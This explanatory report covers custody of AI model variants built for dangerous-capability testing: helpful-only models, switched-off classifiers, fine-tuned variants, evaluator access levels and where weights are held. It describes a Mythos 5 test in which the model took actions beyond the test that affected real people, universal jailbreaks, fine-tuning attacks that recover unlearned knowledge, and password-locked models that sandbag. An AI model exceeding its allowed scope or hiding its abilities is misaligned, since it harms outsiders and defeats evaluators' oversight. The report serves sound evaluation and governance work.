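# Custody of AI model variants made for dangerous-capability testing

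## Test variants of AI models and the organisations that use them

A dangerous-capability test measures how far an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or working out how to make a chemical weapon. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests on their own models, and also let government institutes and a small number of independent organisations test them. The tested model often differs from the public one because testers want a version with the safeguards off, which is roughly what a thief or a successful attacker would have. Custody of such a version means holding it, or the means to run it, and having the duty to protect it and account for it.

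### Where the safeguards sit

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Most users have no access to the weights. They send text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receive text back.

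Some safeguards are in a model's weights. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and usually also to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards are classifiers, separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs and block any that look dangerous. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, count both as refusal, because either way the user gets a reply with no useful information. The difference matters for custody, however. A developer can switch off a classifier for one customer without changing the model, but a version without refusal training is a different set of weights, which someone has to make and store.

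Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, also changes the weights. Developers use it to add refusals, but it can also weaken them or make a model better at a narrow task.

### Three kinds of elicited variant

An elicited variant is a version of a model altered or configured to show its full dangerous capability. The mildest kind is the ordinary model with its classifiers off. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A model in this state may still refuse requests because its refusal training is intact.

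A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but is not given the training that makes it refuse harmful ones. Developers often have no such version left over from training the public model. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train for several aims at once, including refusal, in which case no earlier stage without refusals exists and the developer has to build the helpful-only model separately. Developers have also described their variants imprecisely. Anthropic described "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often they refused, and Meta reported cybersecurity tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused. If a variant still refuses some of the time, its score will be too low, and readers of the results cannot tell by how much.

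The third kind is a model fine-tuned for a dangerous task, for example on questions and answers from the field under test. Testers use it to find out how much better a determined attacker could make the model at that task, so it may be more dangerous than any model the developer keeps for other reasons. People disagree about whether the developer or the evaluator should do this training.

None of this requires a tester to hold the weights. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access to a model by depth. They put helpful-only models and switched-off classifiers under "black-box" access, where the tester only sends queries and reads replies. "Grey-box" access gives limited reach into the model's workings and includes fine-tuning on the tester's own data. "White-box" access gives full reach, including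 the freedom to redefine what the fine-tuning optimises. The scale measures how much a tester can do and see, not how dangerous the variant is. A helpful-only model will answer a question about nerve agents just as fully under black-box access as under white-box access.

### What a refusal hides

Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 of 100 questions about making a chemical weapon, but its safety training makes it refuse 95 of them. It answers the other five and gets about four right. A second model that knows almost no chemistry and refuses nothing also gets four right, so the public versions of the two models have the same test score. If someone steals the weights of both and trains away the refusals, the first model will answer 80 questions correctly, while the second will still get only four right.

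Real models show the same pattern. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) compared four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons work but too innocuous to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70 to 75% right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be weapon maker might send. GPT-4o complied with half of these, and the other three models each complied with under 15%.

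A tester who looked only at compliance would have grouped o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1's refusals concealed far more of the relevant knowledge. These models are long out of date, and the test was a demonstration. Its cut-offs for "dangerous" were arbitrary, and answering chemistry questions is a long way from producing a weapon. Even so, the results clearly show a gap between what a model can do and what it will do for a stranger.

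### Testing before and after safeguards

Evaluators distinguish between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation tests. A pre-mitigation test uses a model without safeguards to estimate what an attacker could do with unrestricted access. A post-mitigation test uses the model with its safeguards in place and measures how well they hold up against attempts to bypass them.

The results are most informative when considered together. If a model shows no dangerous capabilities even without safeguards, Bowen and colleagues regard release as likely to be safe, and weak refusals are mainly a concern for the next, more capable model. If a model has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses harmful requests, the developer may be able to offer it through a restricted API, but must protect the weights from theft and should not give outsiders white-box access. If a model has dangerous capabilities and weak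 refusals, the developer should not release it in any form until its safeguards are stronger.

The middle case depends on the safeguards holding, and so far they have not held completely. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reports that UK AISI found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though the amount of protection varied between companies. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's rules across many requests, even against the best-defended systems. Anyone who obtains the weights through theft or an insider leak can avoid the filters altogether. These risks are the main reason for wanting the pre-mitigation number, which estimates the damage if everything else fails.

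A pre-mitigation test gives only an estimate of a model's capability. The estimate tends to be low, though a test with refusals in place would miss more. Removing refusals does not guarantee that a model performs at its best, because performance also depends on the prompts and the software tools around the model. UK AISI and the security firm Irregular found in joint work that testers also need to let recent models generate a great deal of text before their hacking ability shows.

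Bowen and colleagues work at FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and so has an obvious interest in wider access. But their argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Developers run pre-mitigation tests themselves, and OpenAI published both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results for o1.

### The external evaluators

Much of the public information about who tests which models comes from developers' own documents and survey answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) collects these for eight developers, and its entry for OpenAI's GPT-5 names all six evaluators below. The row for UK AISI also draws on the institute's account of its priorities.

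| Evaluator | What it is | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | British government institute, founded in November 2023 | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse; autonomous action; effects on people and society; strength of safeguards |
| CAISI | US government centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; safeguards |
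| METR | Independent organisation | Automation of AI research; "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself outside human control; sabotage |
| Apollo Research | Independent organisation | Covert and deceptive behaviour |
| SecureBio | Independent organisation | Biological risks, through question sets, longer tasks and expert probing |
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Security firm | Evasion of detection; simulated attacks on networks; finding and exploiting software flaws |

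Testing organisations do not all need the same variant. SecureBio asks the kind of questions that models are trained to refuse, so using a helpful-only model immediately changes its results. Apollo Research mostly wants to know whether the model people will use behaves deceptively, and a version trained differently is a less reliable guide to that.

Unlike the other organisations, the government bodies have access to secret information about threats. They are also becoming more numerous. AISI (2026) lists ten members of an international network of state institutes, from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. CAISI may since have changed its name. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier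 AI development* (2026) mentions a partner called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes a September order telling US agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence".

### What testers asked for and what they have received

The first clear official statement of what testers need seems to be UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. Based on its first year of testing, the institute said that independent evaluators should have a helpful-only version of a model alongside the version meant for release, be able to turn safeguards on and off, and have access to fine-tuning through an API. These requests match the three kinds of elicited variant. The institute did not ask for the weights. With API fine-tuning,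 the evaluator supplies the training examples and the resulting model can stay on the developer's machines.

In the same document, AISI warned that evaluators' work "might lead to AI systems that pose higher risks than the initial systems", and that such systems would need protection to match those risks.

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that government and independent evaluators still mainly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they could get nothing else. By November, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai had each given at least one outside tester a helpful-only or base model with no filters, and Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 2.5 Pro with its filters off. The institute's entry for Anthropic lists early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not the state of their safeguards. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have no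 external testing listed, and no company's entry mentions fine-tuning. The entries show the deepest access that any single evaluator received, mostly as reported by the companies themselves, so the typical evaluator may well have had less.

Testers have also had little time. UK AISI estimates that its most thorough tier of testing can take several weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations. A tester with five days can query a variant someone else has prepared, but will struggle to design, train and check a new one.

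In the United States, NIST (2026) said in May that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". This could cover anything from a model with a disabled filter to a purpose-built helpful-only model. NIST also said that the agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the three companies joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed agreements in August 2024.

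UK AISI's position is less secure because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), it has no legal power to demand a model. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In September Anthropic reportedly left it out of testing for Mythos 5.1. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had examined them, but had withdrawn the request by mid-October.

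Developers also have non-political reasons for caution. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says only that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" to an outside assessor, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) ties any such access to security guarantees from the assessor. Charnock and colleagues favour wider access, but give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to help with a real cyberattack. Harm can also start with the model. In nine of the 43 runs of UK AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

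If the underlying model is dangerous, a variant without refusals is one that Bowen and colleagues would bar from every form of deployment. Testing still requires someone to produce it and give a tester access. Each variant therefore raises four questions: who makes it, whose machines it runs on, who tracks every copy until all are deleted, and who is responsible for the damage if a copy is stolen, is misused or causes harm on its own.

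## Access, possession and control of a variant

A developer that "provides" a model to an evaluator may have given the evaluator either an account on the developer's servers or a file that the evaluator can run, copy and alter. Custody covers both arrangements, although their risks are very different. Different parties can have different powers over the same model, so dividing custody into four powers makes it easier to see who is responsible for what.

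### The four powers

Holding the weights means having a copy that a machine can load and run, so an encrypted file without its key does not count. Unless a technical barrier prevents it, someone who holds the weights can run the model unobserved, fine-tune it and make more copies, even if a contract forbids this.

Running the model means sending it requests and receiving its replies, which requires an account but not the weights. In tests of hacking ability, whoever runs the model usually also decides what it can reach. The UK AI Security Institute tests models as agents, which act through software tools over many steps, and it gave some of them internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the Mythos 5 runs that affected outsiders, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It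 resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring. An evaluator can make all of these decisions without holding the weights.

Changing the model means fine-tuning its weights or altering the setup around it, for instance by switching off a classifier. Two parties can share control over these changes. If the evaluator picks the training examples and the developer runs the training, neither fully controls the result.

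The last power is ending the model's use, either by cutting off access (closing an account or withholding a key) or by deleting a copy. Anyone without access to the stored files can usually only ask for a copy to be deleted and trust the confirmation. Cutting off access or deleting a copy doesn't remove text the model has already written, which may be dangerous if the model is helpful-only.

A custodian's duties should depend on what it could lose through poor security. A thief who took the weights from a developer would have them permanently, whereas the developer could cancel a password stolen from a tester once somebody noticed.

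### Four arrangements

The table applies the four powers to four possible arrangements. The developer normally keeps its original model in all of them, so the entries describe only the variant or copy that the tester uses.

| Arrangement | Who holds usable weights | Who can run it | Who can change it | Who can cut it off or delete it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester queries a helpful-only model on the developer's servers | Developer | Developer and tester | Developer | Developer |
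| Tester's data trains an add-on that stays on the developer's servers | Developer | Developer and tester | Tester chooses the data, developer runs the training | Developer |
| Encrypted weights sit on a government machine and the developer keeps the key | Nobody, until the developer releases the key | Government, with the developer's consent | Depends on what software both sides accept | Developer by withholding the key, government by switching off the machine or erasing the file |
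| Full copy sits on a classified network | Government or its contractor | Government | Whoever can reach the files | Government or its contractor |

When a tester queries a helpful-only model through an account on the developer's servers, the developer keeps custody of the variant. The developer can revoke the account at any time, but the tester keeps the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that are disabled automatically, which would end access even if both sides forgot about the account.

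Easy revocation helps security, but it makes the tester depend on the developer and on anyone who can pressure it. UK AISI had no say in the White House's September request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold back new models, or in the reversal that The Straits Times reported in October. A government can also interrupt access to a hosted model after its release. According to a third-party archive page, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive.

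A developer can fine-tune a model by leaving its original weights unchanged and training an add-on, a much smaller set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when the two are loaded together. If a tester supplies dangerous training examples for the add-on, the developer then has custody of something more dangerous than it had before. The add-on is of little use without the model it was trained for, but someone who stole both would have the complete variant.

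The developer can delete the add-on without changing the original model, but it cannot delete the tester's copy of the training data. That data could be used to fine-tune a different model, including one whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues warn that such datasets could aid misuse if a tester stores them badly or leaks them. The developer has custody of the add-on, and the tester has no easy way to check a claim that it has been deleted.

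When a developer's encrypted weights are stored on a government machine, the developer and the government share custody. The government has the file and the hardware but can't use the weights until the developer releases the key. The weights are most vulnerable while the model runs, because the processors have to work on decrypted weights. On an ordinary server, an administrator could copy them from memory, and the developer would permanently lose control of them. The developer should therefore release the key only to a secure enclave, which is hardware that prevents even the machine's operator from reading the decrypted weights.

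With working enclaves, the developer could withhold the key the next time the model starts. A session already under way would continue until someone stopped it, unless the software needed repeated authorization to keep running. Destroying every copy of the key would make the encrypted files useless wherever they were stored. Charnock and colleagues see promise in enclaves, but they think such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before testers can rely on them at scale.

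A developer has almost no control over a full copy of its model on a classified network. A lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Department of Defense) has produced unusually detailed evidence of this. The department uses Claude Gov, a line of models that Anthropic makes for national security work. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment. Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical way to enforce them.

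In a March memorandum, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations. The government had largely abandoned that argument by the time of the ruling in August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal and that a related case was still before another court.

The government clearly could end its use of the model itself. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, several of them cut off access within days. The Department of War gave its staff 180 days to remove the products from its systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help with a removal, but the company could not have removed the products remotely. It could not have repaired a model remotely either, because changing Claude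 Gov means training a new model and replacing the old one.

Even in this case, "the government" may refer to more than one party. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to its main contractor, and the department has used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. A contractor may therefore store the weights while officials only run the model.

Claude Gov is a working product, not a test variant, although it seems to refuse less than the commercial Claude. A developer that delivered a helpful-only model in the same way would lose as much control over it, and a leak would probably do more damage.

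OpenAI has also put its models on government computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3. An OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes Venado as a shared resource for researchers at Los Alamos and two other laboratories, so staff at all three can run a copy stored only at Los Alamos.

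Contracts are the main remaining protection after such a transfer, and developers disagree about how far to rely on them. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI criticises other developers for removing guardrails from national security models and relying mostly on usage policies. OpenAI was defending its own new Pentagon contract at the time, but the court's findings about Claude Gov do show how little a usage policy can do without technical enforcement.

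### Depth of access and the three access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for external evaluations. Each level defines how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information the developer shares with them and how much time they get. Each higher level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
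| AL1 | Queries to the model, to versions from earlier in training and to helpful-only versions; the model's written reasoning; classifiers on or off | Standing instructions to the model, topics in the training data, outline of the developer's own test results, design of the safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model chooses words, the probability of each word, classifier responses | Detailed account of how the developer ran its tests, settings used when the model runs | At least 20 working days |
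| AL3 | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective that the tester defines, full access to classifiers | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text. Gradients show how a small change to each weight would affect a chosen measure of the output. Both help testers look for abilities that do not appear in the model's answers.

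The three levels are meant to match three standards in the European Union's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. In January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

None of the access levels specifies who holds the weights. A tester can have AL3 access through an API or at the developer's offices without receiving a copy. A scientist at Los Alamos who can only type questions into o3 has much shallower access, even though the weights are on the laboratory's own computer.

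Depth of access and possession overlap when testers can use their access to recover parts of a model. Testers who see word probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers. Charnock and colleagues add that activations and gradients make it easier to recover parts of the model, possibly including weights. Reconstructing an entire frontier model this way would be far harder than copying a file, but a developer that offers AL3 access should not assume that its weights are safe just because it never sent them out. Limits on the number and type of queries would still be useful.

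### What is public about real arrangements

Developers have published much more about what testers could do with their models than about where the weights were. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with CAISI and UK AISI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI received helpful-only variants "with certain guardrails removed", prototypes of new safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards during the tests and stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later looked for security flaws in the released version.

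Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes models "from completely unprotected versions to models with full safeguards". Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version, then refine it against stronger defences. They saw the classifiers' scores directly and used helpful-only variants to measure capability and judge how harmful an output was.

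Neither company says where the weights were during this work. OpenAI's account suggests they were on its own servers, since it kept building new configurations for UK AISI as the testing went on, and there would have been no accounts to ban if the institute had been running everything on its own machines. This reasoning applies to tests of the whole product but is weaker for the helpful-only variants, which OpenAI could have supplied separately. UK AISI's short statement on the same collaborations, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, mentions "in-depth model access" but gives no location.

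The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 indicator comes closest to an answer because it lists how testers accessed the models. Anthropic's external evaluators had API access, and so did the testers who received unfiltered models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai. With an API, the developer or a cloud company working for it normally stores and runs the model, so these entries describe the first of the four arrangements in the table. The evidence is thin, however, because the entries for OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai use almost the same words, "helpful-only" or base model, which look like an option on a questionnaire. Those words also group two different kinds of model, since a base model has only learned to predict text.

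The indicator also shows that a developer can host a variant without keeping a record of how testers use it. Anthropic used settings that prevent the storage of testers' content. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they neither log nor retain inputs and outputs, and OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. This protects the evaluators' test questions, and under the EU code, developers should not undermine a test by storing or analysing its data without permission. But without such records, a developer may not know that someone is misusing a helpful-only model and that it should cut off access. Automatic checks could run without storing anything, though an evaluator working with secret information might object even to those. Limits on the number of queries restrict what someone can do with a stolen account, and they do not require anyone to read the prompts. Google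 DeepMind and xAI had such limits, while Z.ai had none.

More recent evidence is similar. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), UK AISI reports that "the user API" often failed to return summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks, so the institute was using a hosted model for at least some of its tests. Irregular tested the same model in sandboxes without public internet access. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that contains the tools and targets for a test, and the model can run elsewhere and exchange text with it. Irregular's estimate of the API fees for each solved challenge suggests that the model did run elsewhere, but the card's account of those tests does not confirm this.

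CAISI's arrangements are the hardest to classify. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently provide" models with reduced safeguards, which could mean giving CAISI an account or a copy of the model file. Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, some of which may be classified. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so a model tested on one has to run on machines inside it that belong to the government or to a cloud company with clearance. In those cases, a copy has probably left the developer's ordinary servers. The announcement does not say whether any of these models were tested this way, or who could delete them afterwards.

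## Should the developer or the evaluator make the variant?

Whoever trains a variant largely decides how much of the model's ability a test can show. There is little dispute about who should switch off a classifier, because only the developer can do it and it involves no training. People disagree about who should make helpful-only models and models fine-tuned for a dangerous task. Some think the developer should train them and give testers access to the finished models. Others think evaluators should do some of the fine-tuning themselves, usually through an interface that leaves the weights with the developer.

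Fine-tuning can unblock an ability the model already has, for example by removing refusals, or it can teach the model something new. The experiments described below suggest that unblocking often takes very little data and computing power, while teaching takes a lot of both and may still achieve little.

### The case for developer-made variants

The first argument for having the developer make the variant is skill. The developer knows how it trained the model and has the software, data and computing power to train it further. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, it trained dangerous versions of the larger model to see what an attacker could turn it into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) credits this work to a "field-leading training stack". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight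 LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. Few independent evaluators could spend that much on one test.

An evaluator who receives only the finished variant can't tell whether the developer used all its skill to make it. A score of 40% could mean that the model is weak, that training stopped too early or that the developer chose poor training data.

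A variant's test results depend on how the test is run as well as on how well the variant was trained. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test in which models attacked simulated networks. Raising the limit on the text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models. That helps, but an evaluator who relies on it also relies on the developer's view of what the best performance is.

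A second argument is that one variant can serve several testers, which saves work and makes their results easier to compare. OpenAI did this on a small scale with gpt-oss, running its own tests and a set from SecureBio on the same fine-tuned model.

The drawback of sharing a variant is that a fault in it affects every result. Leftover refusals are a likely fault, as the "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" models from Anthropic and Meta showed, and refusals can lower scores a great deal. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the public gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat an estimated expert score of about 20%. If training had removed only half the refusals, every organisation using the variant would have reported a score that was too low, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

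Testers can catch plain refusals by reading the answers. Partial refusals are harder to recognise, because a model that doesn't know the subject may also give a vague or incomplete answer.

The third argument is that having the developer make the variant is more secure, because nobody else then needs write access (permission to change the weights). Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers learn about harmful capabilities and ways around the safeguards, and that this information would help attackers if it leaked.

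However, a developer that makes the variant can influence its score, and it benefits from a low one, which may allow it to release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards. This can affect the result even if the developer is honest, because it has little reason to look for mistakes in the training when the variant scores just below a danger threshold, but strong reason to check the test when the variant scores just above.

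Outside testing does not automatically solve this problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block unfavourable findings. Its suggested remedies include pooled funding, rotating assessors from a list kept by a regulator, and a legal right to publish critical results. These would make it easier for a tester to complain about a badly made variant, but would not improve the variant itself.

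The strength of the incentive varies. OpenAI had already chosen to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, so a low score would have gained it less. With an open-weight model, outsiders can repeat the fine-tuning after release and embarrass a developer that tried too little, but they can't do that with a closed model unless the developer gives them access.

### OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss

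The gpt-oss work is the most detailed public account of a developer making its own dangerous variants. Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. They made a version that almost never refused, then trained further versions for biology and for hacking.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model the company had judged below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The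 two models scored about the same on average across SecureBio's four tests.

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, but it gained very little. It did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, though the difference could have been chance. Without hints, every model tested scored zero on the simulated networks. The researchers tried several other ways to raise performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

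Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so extra training had to teach it new skills, which even a leading developer found hard.

The study also lists reasons why its scores might be too low. The training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, the tools around the model were simple, and OpenAI did not restore the hazardous biology material it had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI used the results in deciding to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in the outcome. It still published enough detail for readers to see where a stronger attempt might differ.

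OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise the method. METR (2025) received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a similarly fine-tuned version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the seven recommendations for drawing out more capability, but only two of the six for additional tests.

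An outside reviewer could improve the variant without training the model. One of METR's urgent recommendations was to train on material closer to a test of laboratory procedures, because o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests but not on that one. OpenAI then added a set of procedures containing deliberate errors. Another urgent recommendation was to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, so that readers could tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

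The review had limits. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and its non-disclosure agreement with METR gave it the right to approve METR's account. It had METR remove one reference to an earlier draft, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also said it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but it would not tell METR what they were, so METR could say whether the training looked thorough but not how close the result came to the thresholds.

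### The case for fine-tuning by the evaluator

The most obvious reason to let evaluators fine-tune the model is independence. An evaluator who trains the model can try methods the developer overlooked and doesn't have to trust that the developer tried hard enough. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks for fine-tuning access as a minimum for testing whether a model might escape human control. It also argues that outside testers should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers rely on, unless the developer can show that outside testers don't need it. Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from this, but the request is modest because the developer has already decided that the access is useful.

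Critics answer that evaluators have less skill and computing power, so their variants may be worse than the developer's. This is a serious problem when the aim is to teach the model something new. If an evaluator with a small budget fails to improve a model's hacking, a well-funded attacker might still succeed. The problem is less serious when the aim is to unblock an ability the model already has. A successful attempt is informative on any budget, because it shows that the model can be made to do the task.

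Evaluators may also have different threat models from the developer's, meaning different assumptions about who might attack, with what resources and for what purpose. If only the developer makes variants, those other threat models go untested. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker who could do a lot of extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. METR notes that this left out cases such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. A government institute may know of other attackers from intelligence reports that it can't share.

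Each new threat model may require another dangerous variant, which someone then has to protect. Five evaluators with two threat models each could produce ten variants, creating more opportunities for theft.

The third reason is secrecy. An evaluator's test questions may be classified, dangerous in themselves, or useless once a developer has trained on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines a "mutual privacy problem" as one in which each side wants to know something that the other wants to keep private. Fine-tuning creates this problem because it needs the developer's weights and the evaluator's data in the same place, and neither side wants to hand over its own. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers protects the weights but exposes the data, unless technical arrangements prevent the developer from reading it.

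Secret data also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the evaluator trained the model on the test. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on its test questions, or on close copies, the model may learn the answers without getting better at the task. Its score will then overstate the danger. Using separate questions for training and testing reduces this risk, but if the same few experts wrote both sets, the model may still learn their habits in writing questions. The developer can't check for this without seeing the questions.

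### What fine-tuning finds that prompting misses

Evaluators would have little reason to ask for fine-tuning if clever prompts worked just as well. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Each version had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case hazardous biology, while leaving the rest of the model intact. The researchers saved eight versions for each of eight unlearning methods and added one that another team had published.

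They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or its internal calculations. The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

The differences were often large. The most successful unlearning method reduced the score on multiple-choice biology questions from 70% to 26%, about what a model would get by guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%.

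The attacks probably uncovered knowledge already in the model rather than adding it, even though the fine-tuning data included biology papers. The training was very short, and the best version from each method scored at most one point above the original model's 70%. If the training had added new biology knowledge, some scores should have been well above 70%.

UK AISI supplied a tougher comparison, a private prompt attack that its staff on the project knew about but their co-authors did not. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also tested nine versions of the same model that other groups had trained to refuse or to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompting.

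All of these models came from one small original, and most had been through unlearning, which few developers use as their main safeguard. Fine-tuning may uncover much less in a good helpful-only version of a frontier model. But the results weaken the objection about skill, since almost any professional evaluator could afford fine-tuning on this scale. They also show that a low score under prompting alone is poor evidence that an ability is absent.

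### Models that hide an ability

A model sandbags when it conceals its capabilities during a test. This could happen because the model pursues its own goal, because of a mistake in training, or because someone trained it to fool evaluators. If developers make the variants, the worst outcome is the last case, in which a developer deliberately gives testers a model that underperforms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic simulated this. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities unless the input contained a secret password. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of task, and Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three did not hide abilities, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The researchers used the passwords to prove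 that the hidden abilities existed and to measure their size.

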